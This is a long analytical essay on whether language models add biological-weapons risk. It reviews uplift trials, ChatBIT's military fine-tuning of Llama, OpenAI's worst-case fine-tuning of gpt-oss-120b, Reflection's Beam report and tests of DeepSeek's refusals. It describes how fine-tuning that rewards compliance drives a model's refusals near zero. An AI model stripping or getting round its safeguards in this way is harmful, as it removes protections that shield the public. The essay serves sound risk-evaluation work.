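Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The more tests they run, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.001 for 50 tests.

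After OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the differences were statistically significant. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, because no correction would have been needed.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote should have been the headline. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without a prior hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and the natural way to answer it was to combine the tasks into one test. Marcus thought the error was probably unintentional, but said it made the risk look smaller than the data suggested.

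Marcus is right about the main point. A correction designed to prevent false alarms is a strange choice for what OpenAI called a "tripwire", and the company warned that missing a real danger could be worse than a false alarm. But a single test is fully convincing only if the researchers choose it before they see the data, and OpenAI does not say that it chose total accuracy as its main measure in advance. He also asked for a larger follow-up with one test registered beforehand.

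Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. A few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its scores on every task. He also cited a fourfold difference on one task, where four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 did without it. Given five successes among 50 people, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

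Marcus and OpenAI both thought the experts had benefited most. The study can't show whether this was because of their expertise or because their version of GPT-4 did not refuse requests. It would have needed a third group of experts, using the ordinary version, to separate the two explanations.

The RAND and OpenAI trials are compatible, so RAND's result does not settle the dispute. OpenAI measured a gain in experts' accuracy of about a tenth of its scoring scale. The same proportional gain on RAND's scale would have been about 0.8 points, at the upper edge of the range consistent with RAND's data.

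### Why neither result settles the case of open weights

Mouton and colleagues state that they did not examine fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. Users of LLM A went back to the internet when it refused their requests, and LLM B's weaker safeguards still seem to have slowed its users down, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the models' knowledge and their refusals. An attacker could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, as the Llama 2 work had shown. The null result is therefore more reassuring about chatbots with safeguards than about open-weight models.

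OpenAI's experts came closer to that situation, but they used a closed model that OpenAI had altered for the study. An open model without refusals might have helped them less if it knew less biology than GPT-4, though further training on scientific papers might have narrowed the gap. Marcus asked the question that matters for policy, whether an open model stripped of its safeguards is more useful to an attacker than a commercial model that still has them, and answered, "At present, we do not know."

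### Coverage and policy

The October report seems to have attracted more news coverage than the January one, although five articles are far too few to measure press attention. Dark Reading, IET, Impakter (in an article by Fischer-Lauder) and Fast Company Middle East covered the October report. DailyAI covered the January report, saying that plans made with a chatbot were slightly less viable and quoting Mouton's warning that future models might do better. RAND promoted both reports to its subscribers, the second under the title *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The October report came out shortly before a British summit on AI safety. Soon after the January report, OpenAI's trial gave reporters something newer to write about.

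Reassuring results were also misreported. The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said OpenAI had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", then called it "barely more helpful than the web". The first claim presents a small, uncertain gain as no gain. A forum post called *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* did the same, though a later update added Marcus's criticism. A news report excerpted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* erred in the other direction, saying GPT-4 gave a significant advantage in total accuracy and omitting the footnote's condition. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* was closer to the finding, and also reported the suspicion that OpenAI was playing down concerns under pressure from lawmakers.

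Influence on government is harder to establish. Two weeks after the October report, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most advanced models to test whether those models could help produce biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues cite the order as a reason for their research, but that doesn't show that the order drew on their earlier report. Walsh mentions that a consortium at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was developing standards for this type of experiment, but does not link that work to either RAND report. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), who criticised alarming headlines about AI and bioweapons, trace official concern to news coverage of the MIT classroom exercise and do not mention RAND's reports.

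### What later work has overtaken

RAND tested models from summer 2023 and said its conclusion applied to that period, so the finding should not be cited as a description of current models. Later trials tested stronger models with more participants, and the 2026 study of novices did find a substantial gain.

RAND has since published a very different assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue from cases, with no control group, and making an explosive is weak evidence about growing a virus. The paper doesn't overturn the 2024 result, but "RAND found no added risk" is no longer a fair summary of what RAND's researchers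 think.

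## ChatBIT: the report that China's military used Llama

Armed forces can download open weights as easily as anyone else. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, two of them from the research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had turned Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a chatbot that answered questions about military subjects. ChatBIT had nothing to do with biological weapons or with making any other kind of weapon, but politicians and commentators soon cited it in arguments about open weights.

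### What the researchers built

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence gathered from public material such as news reports and websites. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The team thought existing models invented facts too often to be used for this work. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters.

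They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that university researchers had made by fine-tuning a Llama model on general conversations. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU and 3.21, 2.26 and 1.59 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. If the reference answer is "The laboratory does research on drones", the false answer "The laboratory does no research on drones" gets full marks for matching single words because it contains all six. The correct answer "It studies unmanned aircraft" gets no marks because it contains none of them.

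A model trained on military dialogues picks up their phrasing, so its scores would probably rise even if its answers were no more accurate. These scores therefore can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

Cheung (2024) gives two sample answers from the paper in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of two measures used to evaluate weapons systems. Developers choose their own examples, so two good answers are weak evidence of ChatBIT's ability, and an analyst could probably have looked up the first answer in a few minutes.

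Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The journal belongs to a military university, but the only grant listed came from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Reuters was fairly careful in its report. The version in the Taipei Times quoted the researchers' hope that ChatBIT would be applied to intelligence analysis, and that its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making "will be explored". Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and noted that the researchers did not say whether it had been put into service. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to its questions.

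Later articles were less cautious. In *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, Nover wrote that ChatBIT would be able to do planning and decision-making work that its developers had only said they would explore. Nover also reported that Meta had taken action against the developers, whereas Reuters had reported only that Meta took measures to prevent misuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, three academic papers confirm the story. Reuters described three papers, but two of them were about other projects, one on electronic warfare and one on policing.

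The Decoder's headline, *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, went further than the article, which referred to researchers. The evidence supports the claim that researchers with military ties built a chatbot. Attributing it to China's military suggests that the PLA ordered the model or planned to use it, and a journal article with two military authors out of six doesn't establish either.

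The most repeated error involved a 90% figure from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the chatbot that ChatBIT was later compared with. Tom's Hardware put the figure in its headline, and TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*, which credited Tom's Hardware, presented it as a target.

| Source | What was about 90% as good | As good as what |
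|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, March 2023 | Vicuna | ChatGPT and Google's Bard |
| Cheung, November 2024 | Vicuna | GPT-4 |
| Reuters, in the Taipei Times | Models that ChatBIT outperformed | "ChatGPT-4" |
| Tom's Hardware | ChatBIT | GPT-4 |
| TechRadar | ChatBIT, as an aim | GPT-4 |

LMSYS had put 80 questions to several chatbots and asked GPT-4, which did not compete, to score the answers. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics. The abstract of the ChatBIT paper doesn't mention GPT-4. Reuters wrote that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance, which is too harsh because the abstract names the four measures they used, though none of them compares ChatBIT with GPT-4.

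Outlets also disagreed about which Llama the researchers had used. Reuters wrote "Llama 2 13B" in the versions carried by the Taipei Times and The Japan Times (2024), but Mobile World Live attributed "early Llama 13B" to the same report, so Reuters may have changed its wording between versions. Zhang and colleagues write LLaMA-13B, the name and spelling of Meta's first generation. Cheung says that the model came from Llama 2, but the details he gives, one trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data and a Meta paper of February 2023, match the first generation. The researchers therefore much more likely used the original Llama.

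The coverage is also inconsistent about dates. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) names the right generation but at one point dates it to 2022, while Nover gives Llama 2 the first Llama's release date. The version error makes ChatBIT look slightly more modern than it was. By the time Reuters published, Meta's largest model had 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as the one the researchers used.

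### A military chatbot and a weapon

ChatBIT was a tool for reading and answering questions about public information. Better intelligence can help an army fight, but that is different from helping to design or produce a weapon. Meta's terms ban military use and espionage separately from weapons development. Reuters quoted an article in the PLA's newspaper about AI speeding up weapons research, but the article was about hopes for AI in general, not results from ChatBIT.

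Cheung describes two other projects that were closer to weapons. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence company, used Llama 2 in a simulation of an aircraft jamming enemy radar. The language model chose the general settings, and a second AI system adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Adding Llama 2 raised the simulation's reward score, which measures the second system's performance, by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, were studying whether Llama 2 could make simulated troops behave more realistically in training exercises.

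The jamming study reports a measured improvement in a military task, which ChatBIT's word-matching scores do not show. But the improvement was only in a simulation, and the engineers who wrote the study worked at a large defence company and could have used another model. To know what Meta's release added, someone would have to run the same simulation with the best Chinese model available at the time.

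### Meta's reply, and the case for each reading

Cheung told Reuters that this was the first "substantial evidence" of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also said the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

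Cheung is more convincing than Meta about Chinese interest in Llama. ChatBIT alone would be weak evidence of systematic interest, but the aviation, Norinco and policing projects show that several Chinese institutions worked with Llama independently. Meta was also wrong to refer to a "single" version, because the aviation and Norinco projects used Llama 2. But Cheung goes too far in writing that such adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". The papers report experiments, and none showed an effect on the armed forces' capabilities.

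Meta had a stronger case in calling the model outdated, but one of its arguments for ChatBIT's insignificance was poor. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at the company, called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Those trillions are used to train a model from scratch, whereas ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned one that Meta had already trained on a trillion tokens. Vicuna's developers used fewer conversations, about 70,000, and their training cost about $300. ChatBIT may have cost a similar amount if its records were of similar length. That low cost suggests that the project was minor.

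The case shows how little a licence can do to control use once the weights are public. Meta's terms prohibited what the researchers did, yet they published an article about it in a military journal. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". That seems fair for a foreign army, but a licence may still deter a company that Meta could sue.

*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports that Meta changed its rules that same month to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence. The commentary presents the change as a company setting its principles aside, but does not claim that the ChatBIT story prompted it. The change is hard to reconcile with Meta's reply, because Meta evidently believed that Llama was useful for intelligence work. The two positions are compatible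 only if the newer models available to American agencies were much better than the one used for ChatBIT.

### What politicians did with the report

Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Reuters report by saying that his ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*.

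That bill was already months old when the report appeared, so the report did not inspire it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024 (*Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to control exports of certain AI systems, according to the committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024).

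McCaul had also described the bill differently then, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it would let officials control closed AI systems without "affecting open-source models". Less than six months later, he cited the misuse of an open model as a reason to pass it. An essay in Just Security argued that the bill could effectively prohibit American companies from releasing open weights. It also argued that China already had models as good as American ones, so the use of a Llama model from early 2023 was no threat, and that restrictions would only give the world market to Chinese developers. Whatever the bill's merits for future models, no export rule could have retrieved the copies of Llama that Chinese researchers already had.

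The Defense Department's response was milder. Its spokesman, John Supple, told Reuters that open models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would keep monitoring what competitors could do.

In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a Senate subcommittee that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) quotes her saying "There's a straight line you can draw" from those briefings to the recent revelations about Chinese military AI, which Roll Call took to mean the Reuters report. WORLD's *Congressman demands Zuckerberg testimony after Meta…* reports the claim more directly, writing that the briefings helped China develop military AI based on Llama.

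ChatBIT doesn't support that claim. Its developers needed only weights already in circulation, data from the internet and modest computing power, and the papers that Reuters and Cheung describe contain no sign of help from Meta. Wynn-Williams may have had other evidence about the briefings.

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing and had proposed a bill to cut AI ties with China, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day, asking him to testify about the allegations (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). In another letter about a year later, released as *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, Hawley cited the whistleblower's testimony that Meta had helped China develop "models the Chinese military uses". That claim at least implicitly included ChatBIT, an experiment that its authors had not described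 as being in service.

### Military use of open models since

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a June report by the security company Recorded Future, provides better evidence of the PLA's interest. It draws on Chinese patents, procurement records and company statements. In December 2024, the month after Reuters' story, Geng and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application mentions Llama and several Chinese open models. Another application, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, describes processing satellite images with two Llama models. Patents show what an organisation has designed, but not whether it uses the design.

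Haver also found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three cases in which the PLA or a defence company had probably bought or tried to buy it for intelligence work. One was a system for spotting early signs of infectious disease outbreaks. The Chinese company TRS claims to have supplied military customers with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek, but Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Haver judges that the PLA "very likely" used open and closed models from both countries, though the benefits remained unclear.

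These findings strengthen Cheung's case that the interest was systematic, but they also support Meta's argument that Llama was replaceable. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek, including some repeats, in military and defence-industry procurement documents, far more than for other Chinese models. Closed weights did not keep American models out of the PLA's plans. In June 2024, one of its institutes applied for a patent that describes fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 service.

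## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

ChatBIT's developers further trained a finished Meta model for a use that Meta's licence banned. Anyone who has the weights can do this, so a company that tests only the version it publishes learns little about what people may turn it into. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, some of its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable adversary could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They trained it to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks relevant to weapons, then compared the result with other models.

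Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

### The imagined adversary

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer: whether somebody could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the capability level OpenAI calls High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The first question is about the model's total capability, whatever other models exist, while the second is about marginal risk, with the open models already released as the baseline.

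Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. They assumed it could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This adversary is much stronger than the outside developers who removed Llama 2's refusals for $200, and resembles a company or a state laboratory more than a lone amateur.

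OpenAI's researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero, and it could still do as well as before on a general science benchmark. The researchers also trained it on biology questions with a web browser, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' biology scores. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods and kept the altered model private. Another version, trained for cyberattacks, never beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

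### Four biology tests

The team compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that had a browser and no refusals. The table gives each model's score as a percentage.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss altered | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
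| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

Gryphon Free Response is a test that requires long written answers about the stages of a biological attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Another language model grades the answers against a list of expected points. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. Removing its refusals alone raised the score to 62.5, far above the experts' score. The higher score probably reflects the grading as much as the model's ability, because a chatbot writes long answers that are likely to cover many of the expected points. OpenAI had suspected a similar effect in its 2024 trial.

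The Tacit Knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by doing a procedure themselves or by knowing others in the field. The 80% in the table is the score for the answers most experts chose. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model scored higher than that.

ProtocolQA is closer to practical lab work. Each of its 108 questions describes a published laboratory protocol containing a serious error, reports the failed result and asks how to fix the protocol. The altered and released versions of gpt-oss both scored well below the median expert's 42%, and even o3 fell slightly short of it.

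Models may have seen published protocols during training, so OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and were not available online. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and no model reached their 80th-percentile score of 36.4%.

SecureBio ran four more tests of biological knowledge. On average across these tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because it finished before they came out.

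Once the team had removed the refusals and added the browser, the biology training raised the four scores in the table by surprisingly little, only 0.3 to 4.6 points. Asking the model the same multiple-choice question many times and taking its most common answer did not help. gpt-oss may already have been close to its limit, or the training may not have been good enough. The experiment can't show which, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were fairly small-scale and their tools simple.

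### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues write that it did worse than o3 on every biology test except Tacit Knowledge, where it scored one point higher. That exception seems to be a mistake, because their own chart shows o3 ahead by 1.2 points and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first on that test. The gap is too small to matter, and correcting the mistake slightly strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

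Scoring below o3 offers only limited reassurance, because o3 was itself close to High. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations (METR, 2025). The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. The case that gpt-oss was not High therefore depended heavily on its weakness at this task.

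Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their scores support this better on some tests than on others. Compared with the best of the three rivals on each test, the altered gpt-oss was 5.3 points behind on Gryphon Free Response and 1.1 ahead on Tacit Knowledge. Its lead was largest on the two troubleshooting tests, ProtocolQA (4.4 points) and TroubleshootingBench (7.3 points). Experts still beat every model on both, and these tests left the most room to improve.

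Some of this advantage came from an unequal comparison. The team did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, and says it therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. These existing open models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest. With equal treatment, the gap might have been smaller, which favours OpenAI's case for release. But the unequal treatment cannot explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss was significantly better than all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench even before the team altered it.

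### What the test could miss

OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives novices, but no novices took part in its tests, and the company inferred the effect on people from a model's answers to written questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, often surpassing experts. High scores are therefore hard to interpret, and so are low ones. A model that finds 28% of the errors in a protocol is a poor substitute for an expert, but it might still help a beginner who would find almost none, and only trials with people could show whether it does.

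OpenAI also judged its own release, though it asked METR, SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang, to criticise the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The changes included more training on faulty protocols, which addressed the altered model's main weakness. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited it to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft, although METR says that its conclusions did not change.

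METR's main remaining complaint was about how OpenAI defines High. OpenAI publishes expert scores for individual tests, but not how many of them a model would have to beat to be classed as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered model scored, but can't check whether those scores should have stopped the release.

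Another problem is that the weights will remain available after attackers' methods improve. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary might do better by using more elaborate tools or restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. METR adds that OpenAI left better-resourced actors out of its threat model. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which somebody else could then misuse.

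I find this objection weaker for gpt-oss than for open models in general.

An attacker who waits a year for better methods will also have better open models to choose from, and would probably start with one of those.

### A baseline that moves

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. During the testing, Chinese developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. This made it easier to argue that the release would add little, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

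Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump, and they advise developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

For example, suppose the best open model scores 20 on a troubleshooting test where a good expert scores 36. Five companies then release models one after another, and each calls its release negligible if the model scores no more than four points above the best open model so far.

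| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model so far | Gain over the original 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 27 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 34 | 4 | 14 |
| E | 38 | 4 | 18 |

All five releases pass, although together they nearly double the score and raise open models above the expert's score. If the companies had instead limited the total gain to ten points above the original score of 20, they would have had to stop and justify release D.

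Company E could reasonably reply that, because Model D is already public, withholding Model E would deny attackers four points at most and deprive everyone else of a useful model. Company D could also complain that a fixed limit penalizes it for gains made by A, B and C, and a competitor that ignores the limit could publish a similar model anyway.

The reply is correct about E's decision alone. It doesn't show that the five decisions were harmless together, because if all five companies had held back, the best open model would still score 20. A company can reasonably discount that possibility if it expects its rivals to release regardless, but it matters if a government or an industry agreement could bind all five, because the choice would then be between a top open-model score of 20 and one of 38.

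Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune, how easy they are to run and how often they invent facts. Wallace and colleagues list these differences and say they left them out of their comparison. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If an equally capable model needs a rack of such processors, releasing gpt-oss-120b gives more people access to the same knowledge.

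### The same argument for Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) relies on the same kind of comparison. Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, is the AI company's first open-weight model. Reflection rated its biological risk as Limited, which it defines as meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". Under this definition, a dangerous model could be rated Limited if equally dangerous open models already existed.

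Reflection compared Beam with a baseline of 12 other open models, which by then included gpt-oss-120b. The expert figures in the table are reference scores reported by SecureBio or taken from the benchmark.

| Test | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Highest score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5 | 8th | 59.3 | 33 |
| Advanced biology | 37.9 | 8th | 47.9 | 14 |
| Virology | 52 | joint 3rd | 56.4 | 21.1 |
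| Work with human pathogens | 61 | 1st | 61 | 31 |

Beam came first on the pathogen test by only 0.3 points and eleventh on two tasks that involved working with DNA sequences, which supports the claim that it was an ordinary member of its group. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, which shows how capable the group had become.

Reflection also ran a small study of 20 people with no scientific education beyond school. It gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, which is newer and generally stronger than the Kimi K2 model OpenAI had tested.

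Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, the same virus used in the Llama 2 hackathon. They could consult only their assigned model and did not know which model it was. Nobody did any laboratory work. The consultancy Nemesys Insights worked with two outside experts to list 14 weighted items that a workable plan should contain, and an expert graded the plans against the list. The items counted for 80% of the final score, and how far the plan got through the sequence of stages counted for the other 20%.

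| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 8 | 9 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |

One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total of 66. Without that person, the mean for the remaining nine would be about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and says the study can show only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

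The study can't show that either, because every group used a model and none used internet search. It could at best show whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, and it was too small to do that reliably. If one novice in ten could match the best plan with Beam's help, a group of ten would still include no such novice about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Reflection treats the score of 56 as an outlier that distorts the average, which is sensible for estimating what a typical novice can do. But an attack needs only one capable group, so the fact that one person without scientific training got much further than everyone else may be the most important result in the study. The score could also have come from luck or from a participant who was unusually good at the task, and a larger study could test these explanations.

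Refusals might also explain some of Beam's low scores. On a separate benchmark of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection doesn't report how often either model refused in the human study. If Beam's participants scored zero because it refused to help, an attacker could remove that obstacle by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI designed its worst-case test to rule out refusals as a cause of low scores, but the biology section of Reflection's report describes no malicious fine-tuning of Beam.

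Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", based on the benchmarks, the refusal tests, the human study and outside evaluations. It also cited the practical barriers to making a weapon and the wide availability of similar models. The benchmark rankings are the best evidence for this judgement, and they make it plausible that Beam gave attackers little they could not already get from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. However, the rankings do not account for efficiency. Reflection says Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class, which would make the same capability cheaper to use.

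## Tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models

In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information about biological weapons. Models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Z.ai (which makes GLM) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi), have since become part of the baseline against which new open releases, including Reflection's Beam, are compared. If those models are more dangerous than anyone has measured, a new model's similarity to them is weak evidence that it is safe.

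### Amodei's remark about DeepSeek

The remark comes from an interview by Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. Amodei said that Anthropic routinely tests various models for national security risks. One test checks whether a model produces information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in a textbook. On that test, he said, DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested".

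"Worst" could mean that the model knew the most or that it refused the least. Amodei's explanation, that it had no blocks, is about refusals and does not show whether the model's answers were better than other models' answers would have been without safeguards.

He also said that he did not think DeepSeek's current models were dangerous in this way, although later ones might be. According to ChinaTalk's transcript of the same interview, he thought a model's power mattered most, and that a model without much power was "not concerning either way", whether or not its weights were open.

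Outsiders could not check the result. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance* reports that Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested or how the test worked, and that neither company answered questions from the news site TechCrunch. It is also unclear whether Anthropic used DeepSeek's own service or a downloaded copy, which would bypass any filter on that service.

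Amodei runs a competing company and used the interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so there is good reason to want the data. But his claim about refusals had some independent support. All Global News reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, had recently tried harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model and found that it blocked none of them, though the prompts did not concern biological weapons.

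TechCrunch's article, which Kowatek reposted as *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’ on a critical bioweapons data*, opened by saying that DeepSeek had "generated rare information about bioweapons". This may be true, since the test was designed to look for such information, but Amodei's quoted remark establishes only that nothing stopped the model from generating it. Nerdschalk said that DeepSeek had "failed" the test, although Amodei had ranked it against other models without giving a pass mark.

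### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Anthropic's test was private, but many developers use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test to measure a model's knowledge of laboratory work. The test, to which dozens of virologists contributed, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on it. A harmless question in the same style might describe a yeast culture that has stopped growing and list several statements about the likely cause.

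According to Reflection, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| About three dozen leading experts, each taking part of it | 22% |
| Novices with language models | 28% |
| Best of the 13 open models that Reflection tested | 56.4% |
| Leading models in early 2026, without a human | 55–61% |

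All the figures except Reflection's come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. At first glance, they suggest that experts are wrong about virology most of the time. The scoring rule makes them look worse than they are. Suppose each question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then *p*⁵:

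- 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22
- 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59

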